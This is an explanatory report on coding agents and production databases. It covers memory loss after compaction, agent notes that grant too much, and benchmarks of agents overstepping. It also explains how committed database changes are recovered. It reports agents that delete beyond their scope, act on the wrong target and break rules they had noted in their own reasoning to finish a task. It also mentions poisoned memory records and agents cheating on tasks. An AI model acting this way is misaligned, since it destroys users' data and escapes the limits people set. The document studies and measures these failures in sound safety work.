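If compaction removes a rule, the harness can insert it again. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness stores the rules separately and adds them word for word after each compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, with about 47 extra tokens. The agents did not become too cautious. With the rule pinned, they completed 99% of similar but permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary full history.

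Pinning requires someone to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small model that reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions they had inserted. When they attached it to the compacted history, models chose the compliant answer to a two-option question in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54%.

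In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the first message after compaction restated the instruction. That is fewer than 30, but well above the zero in Chen's tests. One possible reason is that some summaries changed the task as well as omitting the instruction. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email. The restated instruction then conflicts with a summary that presents the forbidden action as the task. So a harness that restores "ask before dropping tables" may also need to correct a summary that lists dropping tables as the next step.

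### Instruction files

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md can carry facts from one session to the next. Codex and Cursor read AGENTS.md, a shared format for these files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects have adopted AGENTS.md.

Sundarani proposes five rules about databases for such a file. One forbids the agent to reset a database, drop a table or delete data without a person's explicit confirmation, unless the database is a temporary one the agent created for the current task. Another requires the agent to create a temporary database whenever it needs one for testing, rather than use the address it finds in the settings. Prisma sells the service that the post recommends for creating these databases, but the advice doesn't depend on the supplier.

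A few lines like these would give a new session much of the information it lacks, but they cover only what somebody anticipated and stay accurate only if somebody updates them. A team can easily record which database is live, but it is less likely to record that a colleague emptied a table for a test this afternoon, or to delete the notice about a freeze on the day the freeze ends.

The agent may also ignore the file. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned the instructions in real projects' files into automatic checks and ran them on changes that agents had committed. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and never followed others. Because the method examines committed code, it can't show whether an agent asked for confirmation before running a command on a database.

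### How stored memories go wrong

Notes that agents write for themselves can create the third problem on the list, a record that no longer matches the system. At DataTalks.Club, too, the harm came from restoring the old state file rather than from a missing record.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions, and describe several ways in which a stored record can mislead:

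- A stale record was once true. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the memory system ranks it as a better match for the current task.
- A poisoned record was never true or never legitimate. Text from a web page or a tool's output enters the notes during an ordinary session, and affects the agent's actions long after its source has gone.
- An unauthorised record gives the agent a power that nobody currently grants. A stored credential may still work after its owner meant it to lapse, or a permission for one task may carry over to the next.

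Correcting a single note may not be enough, because other notes can depend on it. If a team promotes its staging database to production, every note that lists it as safe for experiments becomes dangerous. Ding and colleagues report a benchmark in which memory systems had to update dependent entries when one entry changed. The systems scored 3% on one such task and 1% on another. In another study they cite, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source was worse than an empty one, because the agent was confident in the conclusion and could not correct it.

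Telling an agent that it was wrong may leave the false claim in its saved notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that editing the notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. Two rounds of editing reduced later failures from about 36% to 30%, even though three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. The failure rate was roughly the same when the false claim had been confined to a single session.

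Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, only 72 deal with what authorises a record to influence an action, and only 27 with any way of rolling back stored state. They describe these counts as rough estimates, but both topics remained underrepresented after targeted searches for such work.

### Notes that grant too much

An agent's memory can cause harm even if every entry began as a reasonable request. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused development token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

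In a fresh session, the same model received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes. Each task contained a problem that the agent would find if it inspected the situation or asked the user. Without a note, agents went ahead unsafely in under 1% of episodes. With the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. One agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The notes also made agents skip safety checks they could have run without bothering anyone.

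Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. A user had waived confirmation during one clean-up, but the note recorded a general wish not to be asked. Liang and colleagues count a note as too broad if it covers any situation in which the original conversation does not justify the behaviour. By this standard, 93% of 599 notes were too broad. If an agent follows such a note exactly, its rate of harmful actions equals the share of its later tasks in which acting without a check is harmful.

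Better notes would not entirely solve the problem. When Liang and colleagues gave the two models the full transcript of the chore, which added nothing to what the user had said, the models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes because they inferred a general permission from a specific one.

The rates don't predict how often an agent with a memory will damage a real database, because the tasks were simulations and the experimenters designed each one so that the remembered habit did not fit. But the tasks closely resemble ordinary work with a coding agent, and tired developers often tell an agent to stop asking. A saved note of that instruction makes the agent least likely to ask when asking would help most.

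### Does experience improve a migration agent?

Whether lasting memory is worth any new risks depends on how much it helps. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of this with an agent that translates code from Oracle's database to PostgreSQL. The two products use different dialects of SQL, so a company that switches has to rewrite many commands. The agent saved its earlier attempts, with a verdict on each, and retrieved similar ones for each new task. The underlying model did not change.

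Memory gave no clear benefit on test items that didn't share a reference example with the training items. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a related example from PostgreSQL's documentation. Across all 367 test items, memory raised the score by 0.015 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.025), but the researchers then found that 72% of the items had the same reference example as a training item. On the 103 items without this overlap, the gain was 0.002, and its interval included zero. A simple program that copied the reference example of the most similar training item scored 0.222, while no system with a language model exceeded 0.163.

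Grynets and colleagues then repeated the test with the data split again so that no reference example appeared on both sides. Memory added 0.005, and the interval again included zero. Most of the apparent gain per item came from a single example that 42 test items shared.

This is a weak test of memory in general. During the repeat, none of the agent's own translations passed the check for good examples, so the memory contained only examples of failure. The score measured similarity to a documentation example, not whether the code worked or whether a command damaged data. The study's firmest lesson is that an agent can appear to learn from memory when the memory is only leaking the answers.

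Grynets and colleagues had more success in a separate project, where people decided which lessons to keep. They tested one change to the prompt or the harness at a time, using criteria written beforehand, and judged the translations against Oracle's real output. In about four weeks, demonstrably correct translations rose from 98 of 216 to 167 of 224. Fixes to the harness accounted for much of the improvement. This is also a form of lasting memory, but it is kept in the surrounding software, and a person reviews what goes into it.

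### When the rule was in view

Memory can help only if the agent would have acted differently with the information. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents often would not. It tested 12 open models in seven simulated organisations, with staff directories, internal documents and work tools, on tasks in which the goal conflicted with a rule. For example, a model might have to clear out old mailboxes when some were under a legal hold. The agent could follow the rule and report that the work was incomplete, or break the rule and finish.

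In one version, the user stated the rule in the request. In another, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. Lee and colleagues ran both versions with and without what they call persistence: an instruction to see the task through, and up to six automatic messages sending the agent back to work if it stopped early. Developers commonly give long-running agents similar instructions. The average rates of violation were:

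| Where the rule was | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations with persistence, the document's rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning before breaking it. For tasks that could destroy data the organisation had to keep, moving the rule from the request to a document raised violations by 38 points even without persistence, the largest increase of any category.

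These rates come from tasks designed to be impossible to finish without breaking a rule, and ordinary work presents that choice far less often. The rates also varied widely by model. With the rule in a document and persistence on, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 90%.

These results differ from Chen's, in which no model broke a rule that was in view. However, Chen's agents received the rule in the conversation and could refuse the request without penalty. Lee and colleagues' agents also usually followed the rule when it came from the user. Where an agent finds a rule therefore matters, as well as whether it has the rule. A team that records its freeze only on an internal web page, where the agent can read it, would do better to put it in the request. Lee and colleagues did not test files such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads with the agent's other instructions. Agents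 may therefore give these files more weight than a document they open during the work.

Other experiments also suggest that agents break rules they can still access. Agents in Salle and colleagues' programming tasks began to cheat before the first compaction, while the rules against it were still in the context, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. *TellOnce* (2026) describes 142 cases in which a coding agent violated a correction from its user, and distinguishes having access to a preference from complying with it. A better memory would have added nothing at PocketOS, because the rules were already in the agent's standing instructions.

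When agents in Lee and colleagues' sample broke a rule under persistence, they justified it by the user's goal in 83% of cases. In the most common pattern, the normal command failed and the agent turned to an emergency option that the tool offered, although the task did not meet the conditions for using it. In one case, the agent had just written out the condition that its task did not meet.

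## How often do agents act on the wrong target or go too far?

Many damaging commands break no stated rule. A user makes a reasonable request, and the agent applies it to the wrong object or does more than the request needed. In 2026, several research groups measured how often this happens when nobody is attacking the agent. Their results range from 0.2% to 92% of runs, depending on the agent and the test. The range is this wide largely because the groups counted different things.

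### One task in 32 wordings

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of task from software operations, such as deleting old build files, restarting a service or silencing an alert. For each task, they wrote one fully explicit request and then varied it in three ways:

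- Intent, in four levels: how clearly the request states the action.
- Target, in four levels: how precisely the request identifies the object to act on.
- Blast radius, in two levels: whether the request places the action on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task, and 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts. The files, tools and correct action are the same for all 32 wordings of a task, so systematic differences in behaviour come from the wording.

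One of the tasks is to delete a stale branch, a separate line of work on a project's code that nobody uses any more. Suppose the user means the branch `test-login`, and a colleague is still working on another branch, `test-payments`. The wordings below illustrate the benchmark's definitions.

| What changes | Request |
|---|---|
| Nothing; fully explicit | Delete the branch `test-login` in the practice repository. |
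| Intent is vaguer | We're finished with `test-login` in the practice repository, so sort that out. |
| Target is vaguer | Delete the old one in the practice repository. |
| Blast radius is larger | Delete the branch `test-login` in the repository that every team releases from. |

After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. If the agent deleted `test-login` and nothing else, the run is a safe success. If it deleted `test-payments`, it acted on the wrong target. If it deleted every branch whose name starts with `test-`, or forced the deletion with a more powerful command than the job required, it exceeded its scope. A run can do both, and Ji and colleagues call either an overstep.

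Each task is linked to a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, though sometimes loosely. The source for the stale-branch task is GitLab's accidental deletion of a production database in 2017. The tasks deal with branches, builds, releases and servers rather than database tables.

### Two ways to count the same mistakes

Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of harness and model on the full set of prompts, with approvals turned off. Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs" without specifying that it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

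| Harness and model | Acted (% of all runs) | Overstepped (% of all runs) | Overstepped (% of runs in which it acted) | Asked a question (% of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
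| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |

The two measures are related by a simple product:

oversteps among all runs = share of runs in which the agent acted × oversteps among those runs

For Codex, this is 48.1% × 67.8% = 32.6%. DeepSeek-V4 overstepped in the largest share of all runs because it acted far more often than the others. Once it acted, it was no less accurate than most of them. It also had the most safe successes, at 36.8% of all runs, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

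### Unclear targets

An unclear target did much more harm than unclear intent, and the blast radius made almost no difference. The table shows shares of the runs in which the agent acted, pooled across the five combinations.

| What changed | Safe success | Wrong target | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
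| Blast radius, from small to large | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

When a request says "the old one" and several branches fit, no agent can reliably pick the one the user meant, so the fall to 8.6% doesn't mean that agents became bad at deleting branches. The safe response is to ask, so it is more telling that agents still acted in about 60% of runs when the target was vaguest, compared with 71% when it was clearest. Based on these rates and the table, oversteps rose from about 23% of all runs with the clearest target to about 54% with the vaguest.

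Agents could often recover from vague intent if the target was clear, because the target limited what they could reasonably do. But even when the target was precisely named, about a third of the runs in which agents acted went wrong, mostly because they exceeded the scope. Some of the requests with precisely named targets had vague intent, so this figure doesn't measure how agents handle fully explicit requests.

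The agents acted at nearly the same rate whether the request described a contained system (65.5% of runs) or a shared or production one (64.0%), though a careful engineer would hesitate more before changing a production system. This test of blast radius is weaker than the other two because it has only two levels and changes only the wording of the request. Still, the agents' lack of response to blast radius was consistent across all five combinations.

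The type of system affected how often agents exceeded their scope more than the warning about it did. Agents exceeded their scope in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that changed a single object, such as a branch or a build file. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic settings, and in 77% on infrastructure and monitoring. Many services share these settings, so a change meant for one service can affect others. A production database is more like these settings than like a branch, because many programs depend on it.

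People often describe databases just as vaguely. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes an experiment on different database engines in which one prompt begins "Staging is full of junk from last sprint's tests." The agent has to decide which rows are junk and make sure it is working in staging. The agent at DataTalks.Club faced a similar problem when Grigorev asked it to delete only the duplicates.

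### Asking or guessing

When the agents in UnderSpecBench didn't act, they usually asked a question or stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run of the command. They refused outright in at most 2.5% of any combination's runs. Ji and colleagues used a language model to sort these endings into categories, and a person who checked 100 of its classifications agreed with 85.

Agents checked with the user more often as the target became vaguer, but responded less consistently to vague intent. Claude Code with Haiku checked in 30% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63% at the third level and 50% when it was vaguest. A larger blast radius made it check only slightly more often, in 47% of runs instead of 42%. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the model an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while a mention of production signals danger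 but leaves no obvious gap for the user to fill.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the model. Haiku asked often in both of its harnesses, while DeepSeek-V4 hardly ever did. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions, but they did not test that explanation by adding or removing such a tool.

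A user can reduce the need for questions by naming the table, rows and environment in the request. This takes little effort, but the user has to know the right target. A developer who asks an agent to find and remove duplicate records can't list them in advance. The agent can first produce the list for the developer to approve before it deletes anything.

### Doing more than the task needs

An agent can also start with the right target and then do more than it was asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything. An ordinary test of coding ability would have counted the run as a success because the agent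 completed the task.

Their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, has 500 such scenarios. Each one lists forbidden actions in advance, such as changing or deleting files outside the task or reading sensitive files, and a program searches the record of each run for them. In about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models, the rate of forbidden actions ranged from 0.2% for OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7 to 27.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers checked a sample of 50 runs. The program had flagged 25 of them, and the reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

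The overall rate is a poor guide to the danger for databases, because the scenarios cover 24 kinds of behaviour. In a repeat of the experiment, Qu and colleagues reported separate results for 25 scenarios about destroying data. Claude Code and OpenHands took no forbidden actions in these scenarios, while Codex took them in 2.7% of runs and Google's Gemini CLI in 12.8%. But Claude Code exposed personal information in 60% of runs and changed settings in 45%.

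In 76 scenarios, the researchers also gave Claude Code the same task with and without a passage explaining what the user had consented to. Removing the passage raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. A test that spells out the limits may therefore mainly measure whether an agent can follow written limits, rather than whether it can infer them.

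The size of this effect is uncertain. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files and other features, stating the limits lowered the rate by about 3 percentage points for the two models that the researchers analysed this way, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Stating the limits takes little effort, but the larger figures come from scenarios that the researchers selected by hand.

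### Searching for the worst cases

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to trigger the same kind of behaviour more often. They ran 20 combinations of agent and model 500 times each. Each combination had at least 15 runs for every kind of overeager behaviour, and a program assigned the remaining runs mainly to the types of scenario that had most often caused that combination to misbehave. The program also added text or files that put mild pressure on the agent. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.5% were overeager, ranging from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

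These results reverse the earlier ranking of the agents. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands had a rate of 1.1% in OverEager-Gen but 42.8% in SNARE, while Claude Code's rate fell from 27.7% to 19.6%. A change in scoring probably explains part of the reversal. SNARE counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves any unrequested file behind or removes one, even if the user would not have minded. An agent that routinely writes a short notes file would do badly on this measure without putting any data at risk.

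Both studies conclude that the harness has more influence than the model. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation and the model for 21%. That conclusion may well be right, but the studies' rankings conflict, so a developer can't use them to determine which harness is safest to connect to a database.

### Choosing a dangerous method and missing a warning

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated software projects. In 289 of the tasks, an attacker has hidden malicious instructions in the project, so the results for these tasks and the benchmark's overall figures are weak evidence about agents' own mistakes. The other tasks, which fall into two groups, involve no attacker.

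In 186 tasks, the request is reasonable but the agent can choose a dangerous way to fulfil it, such as resetting a whole database when a small, targeted change would do. On average, 68.3% of the counted runs were harmful. The rate was 60.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using when it lost its volume, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4.

In another 241 tasks, something in the project shows that the requested action would be unsafe, for example a settings file showing that the database to be reset is the production one. On these tasks the average rose to 82.5%, with 63.1% for Opus 4.6 and 66.5% for GPT-5.4. Opus and GPT-5.4 were also the most likely to stop on safety grounds only after doing the damage, which happened in 9.0% and 7.4% of their harmful runs across the whole benchmark.

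Hu and colleagues left out runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused without good reason. They also counted a run as harmful even when the model only recommended an unsafe action. The language model that checked the results could not overturn a flag from the program's rules. Each choice has a reason, but together they raise the rates.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these benchmarks that deals entirely with databases. It puts agents in charge of running databases with faults to diagnose and repair, where several repairs may work but have different side effects. According to Kaya and colleagues, it contains 106 PostgreSQL scenarios, and agents lose points for unsafe actions. These tasks are closer to a database administrator's job than deleting a branch is, but each agent attempts each scenario only once, so the results can't show whether an agent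 would repair the same fault safely every time or was lucky.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The table shows how differently the four benchmarks with published rates define a bad run.

| Benchmark | What counts as a bad run | Runs in the denominator | Range across agents or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnderSpecBench | Wrong object changed, or scope exceeded | All runs | 27.0–46.3% |
| UnderSpecBench | Same | Runs in which the agent acted | 55.8–67.8% |
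| OverEager-Gen | An action on a list of forbidden ones | All completed runs | 0.2–27.7% |
| SNARE | A forbidden action, or any unrequested file added or removed | All runs | 4.8–57.2% |
| SABER, dangerous methods | Unsafe action taken or recommended | Excludes failures and needless refusals | 60.2–75.9% |
| SABER, warnings in the project | Same | Excludes failures and needless refusals | 63.1–91.9% |

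Approvals also affect the results. UnderSpecBench let agents run every command without confirmation, as many developers do. A person asked to confirm commands would probably have stopped some of the mistakes, though developers may approve too readily. In OverEager-Gen, Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its asking before it continues.

All four sets of tasks also give agents more opportunities to overstep than ordinary work does. OverEager-Gen includes a scenario only if a scripted careless agent takes forbidden actions that a scripted careful one avoids. SNARE is designed to return to the scenarios that best elicit overstepping. Every SABER task has a harmful path. In UnderSpecBench, only one wording in 32 is fully explicit, and each level of vagueness appears equally often. If a team's requests nearly always name the target, its agents should overstep less often than UnderSpecBench's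 average suggests.

Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, but most of the factors they cite would tend to make the real rate lower. They note that real organisations have people who approve actions and more surrounding information that helps to identify the target.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

The strongest commercial models in these tests are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer versions have since replaced both. UnderSpecBench used smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether its results apply to those models' successors depends on why agents overstep.

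Greater capability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In SABER, the harmful rate for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fell only from 78.6% to 73.4% as the model grew more than fortyfold. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed at fewer tasks than the older DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher harmful rate (79.6% versus 72.4%). A model that can get more done also has more chances to do harm. These harmful rates include the tasks with hidden malicious instructions.

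A later test gives more reason for optimism. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran 682 of SABER's tasks after correcting rules that had flagged harmless runs. Without any approval step, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks and the newer GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. Hu and colleagues' original figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 69% of all runs, counting the excluded ones, so better scoring may explain much of the drop to 52.7%. It can't explain the gap between the two models, because Wu and colleagues scored both in the same way. Their figures include the tasks with hidden instructions. With only one model from each developer, we can't tell whether GLM-5.3-Flash caused less harm because it is newer or because of its training or design.

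The percentages are therefore likely to go out of date quickly. The effect of an unclear target should last longer, because skill alone can't reveal which of several plausible tables a user meant, although a better model can look for more clues and ask sooner. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied a website's database and GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders. These cases show that newer models still sometimes get the target wrong, but not how often.

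### From a test rate to an incident rate

None of these percentages estimates how often agents damage production databases. For that to happen in a given session, several conditions have to hold together:

P(damage) = P(exposure) × P(overstep, given exposure) × P(nothing stops it, given an overstep) × P(harm, given that nothing stops it)

An agent is exposed when it has a task that could go wrong and access to a database that matters. The benchmarks create this exposure deliberately and usually remove the controls, so they estimate only the second factor, how often exposed agents overstep, and only for their own mix of tasks. Many of the oversteps they count, such as creating an extra file or deleting a branch that a colleague can restore, would do little harm outside the test.

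Suppose one session in 10,000 combines a vague deletion request with access to production, and the agent oversteps in 40% of those sessions. Suppose also that permissions or a person stop nine out of ten of these mistakes, and the rest all do damage. Then one session in 250,000 does damage. The 40% is within the range that UnderSpecBench found, but the other numbers are invented. If one session in 100 combined such a request with production access, the same agent with the same controls would do damage in one session in 2,500.

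## Why can a committed change to data not simply be undone?

When nothing stops a mistaken command, the harm depends largely on where the old data still exists. Before a change is committed, one short command discards it. Afterwards, somebody has to find the old values in a log, a backup or another server, and restore them without losing later changes.

### What happens at the commit

Suppose an agent opens a transaction and raises a product's price from 20 to 25. `ROLLBACK` can easily restore the old price because it is still in the database. MySQL and MariaDB, two closely related open-source databases, normally store tables using a component named InnoDB. Before InnoDB modifies a row, it copies the difference into an undo log and links the row to that older version, according to MariaDB. If the agent deletes a row, InnoDB only marks it for deletion until the transaction ends, so that `ROLLBACK`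 can restore it. PostgreSQL also keeps the old version of a row for a while after an `UPDATE` or `DELETE`.

When a transaction commits, the server writes the change to a log on disk before it reports success. PostgreSQL follows this order so that a crash can't erase, for example, a cash withdrawal just after the customer has left the bank. Other users now see the new value. Once no open transaction needs the old version, a background process removes it. MySQL calls this a purge.

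After a commit, `ROLLBACK` has no open transaction to cancel. The old value may stay on the disk for a while, but ordinary SQL commands can't normally retrieve it. Undoing the change therefore means making a new change that restores the old value from another source.

Replit's rollback feature is different from the SQL command. It returns to an earlier stored copy, so it can work after a commit.

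### The log, backups and replicas

PostgreSQL's write-ahead log records every change to the database's files, mainly so that the server can repair the database after a crash. Because changes reach the log first, the server can redo any that had not yet reached the data files, as Crunchy Data's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains. The log is built to repeat changes rather than reverse them, so replaying all of it after a mistaken `UPDATE` repeats the mistake.

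MySQL and MariaDB keep another record of changes, the binary log. If the log stores complete rows, it can also be used to undo changes. MariaDB's *Flashback* describes a tool that does this by turning each logged `INSERT` into a `DELETE` and each `DELETE` into an `INSERT`, and by swapping the old and new rows of each `UPDATE`. The tool can't reverse commands that drop, empty or alter a table.

A backup is a copy of the database as it was at one moment. A snapshot is a similar copy, usually made by the storage system or cloud provider. A replica is a second server that continuously applies the changes made on the first, so its copy is nearly up to date.

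Replicas help when a machine fails, but they give little protection against a valid command with the wrong effect. A replica applies a mistaken `DELETE` like any other change, often within a second. Cianos describes an accident at the social network IMVU that damaged the database its file storage depended on. The engineers recovered the data from a replica only because it had fallen behind under heavy traffic. IMVU then began to delay its replicas on purpose.

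AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* describes a replica that can be set to apply changes up to 24 hours after the main server. With a delay of one hour, a mistake made at 14:00 reaches the replica at 15:00. A team that notices at 14:45 has 15 minutes to pause the replica, and can then move it forward to just before the mistake. This is usually faster than restoring a backup. But if someone promotes the replica to main server without setting a stopping point, it immediately applies all the waiting changes, including the mistake.

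### Backups that disappear with the data

PocketOS's backups were in the volume that its agent deleted, and DataTalks.Club lost its automated snapshots along with its database. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains how automated snapshots can be lost this way. Whoever deletes a database chooses whether to keep its automated backups, and if they choose not to, AWS deletes the backups in the same region. Manual snapshots survive, and so do automated backups copied to another region.

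By default, Terraform deletes a database's automated backups when it deletes the database, according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, a request from engineers who wanted to keep the backups. A customer who pays for daily backups can therefore lose all of them through one `terraform destroy`. AWS advises anyone who deletes a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery may be possible for up to six days. Grigorev got his data back this way, but a team should not rely on support to recover theirs.

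Other systems have similar defaults. Huawei Cloud automatically deletes a database's backup files along with the database, and tells customers to make a manual backup first if they want to keep the data. MySQL writes its binary log to the same directory as the data by default, according to MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Binary Log*. Deleting the disk that holds this directory removes both the data and the record of how it changed.

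### Point-in-time recovery, step by step

Point-in-time recovery starts from an old backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment. The administrator must have set it up before the accident. PostgreSQL normally recycles old log files, so a server that doesn't archive them can't replay them later.

PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* gives the procedure, which in slightly condensed form is:

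1. Stop the server. If there is room, copy its current files somewhere safe, or at least the newest log files, which may not be in the archive yet.
2. Delete the server's files and restore the backup in their place.
3. Remove any old log files that came with the backup, and put back the recent ones saved in step 1.
4. Tell the server where to find the archived log and at what time to stop.
5. Start the server, which replays the log up to that time.
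6. Inspect the data while keeping ordinary users out. If the stopping time was wrong, begin again. Otherwise, let the users back in.

The procedure restores everything on the server, not just one table. It can also take a long time if the last backup is old, because the server has to replay every change since then.

The PostgreSQL manual gives the example of someone who drops a table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday and doesn't notice the mistake until noon on Wednesday. Restoring the database to 5:14 p.m. on Tuesday brings the table back but removes Wednesday morning's work. PostgreSQL gives the restored database a new "timeline" so that its log doesn't overwrite the old one. If the administrator later needs something from Wednesday morning, they can run another recovery along the original timeline, provided its log files still exist.

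With MySQL, an administrator can also skip the mistake and replay the changes after it. Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* gives an example in which a `DROP TABLE` occupies positions 232 to 355 in the log. The administrator restores a backup that ends at position 155, replays the log from 155 to 232, and then resumes at 355, which repeats every change since the backup except the drop. This works well if the later changes don't depend on the mistake, but after a bad `UPDATE`, some of them often do.

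### A shop with 40,000 wrong orders

Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 orders. At 14:00, an agent tries to set a flat delivery charge of $5 on some test orders, but its `UPDATE` matches 40,000 real orders and overwrites their varied charges. Somebody notices at 14:45. By then, customers have placed 900 new orders, and staff or customers have made legitimate changes to 300 of the damaged orders.

The shop has three main options:

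| Method | Damaged orders | 900 new orders | 300 orders changed again | Does the shop stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database to 13:59 | All 40,000 charges restored | Lost | Later changes lost | No |
| Restore it, replay the log and skip the `UPDATE` | At least 39,700 restored | Kept | The $5 may come back | No |
| Restore a separate copy and merge | 39,700 restored by a script | Kept | A decision on each | Yes |

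The first option also loses every other change since 13:59, including changes to the 960,000 undamaged orders and to all the other tables.

Skipping the `UPDATE` does not fix the 300 orders if the log stores complete rows. When a clerk marked one of these orders as dispatched at 14:20, the log recorded the whole row, including the wrong $5, so replaying that entry puts the $5 back.

For the third option, the team restores the backup to a spare server, replays the log to 13:59, and copies the old charges into the live table. Before copying, it must find the 300 damaged orders that have changed since the `UPDATE`. It can do this by restoring a second copy to just after the `UPDATE` and checking which damaged orders differ in the live table. A script can fix the other 39,700, preferably inside a transaction so that the team can check the result before committing.

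The right answer for each of the 300 depends on what changed. Suppose the original charge was $12:

- A clerk has only marked the order as dispatched. The charge should return to $12 and the order should stay dispatched.
- The customer has switched to express delivery, and staff have entered a new charge of $20. The $20 should stay.
- A clerk has halved the charge as an apology, from $5 to $2.50. The correct charge is $6, which is in neither copy.

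A script can handle the first case and perhaps the second, but someone has to find out what the clerk intended in the third. If each of the 300 takes two minutes, the decisions alone take ten hours. Delay makes this worse, because at the same rate of business a full day would bring 28,800 new orders and changes to as many as 9,600 of the damaged orders.

### What each command leaves behind

A backup from before the mistake, together with an archived log, can help recover the data after any of the four commands below. The commands differ in what other means of recovery they leave.

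| Command | What remains in the live database | What a log of complete rows can provide |
|---|---|---|
| `UPDATE` | Every row, but with some wrong values | The old values |
| `DELETE` | The table and any rows that did not match | The deleted rows |
| `TRUNCATE` | An empty table | No copy of the removed rows |
| `DROP TABLE` | Neither the rows nor the table's definition | No copy of the removed rows |

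`TRUNCATE` empties a table like a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause, but doesn't go through the rows one by one. According to PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE*, the command also frees the disk space immediately, whereas rows removed by `DELETE` stay on disk until a clean-up. Even a transaction that began reading the database before the `TRUNCATE` committed may find the table empty afterward, according to PostgreSQL's *Caveats*.

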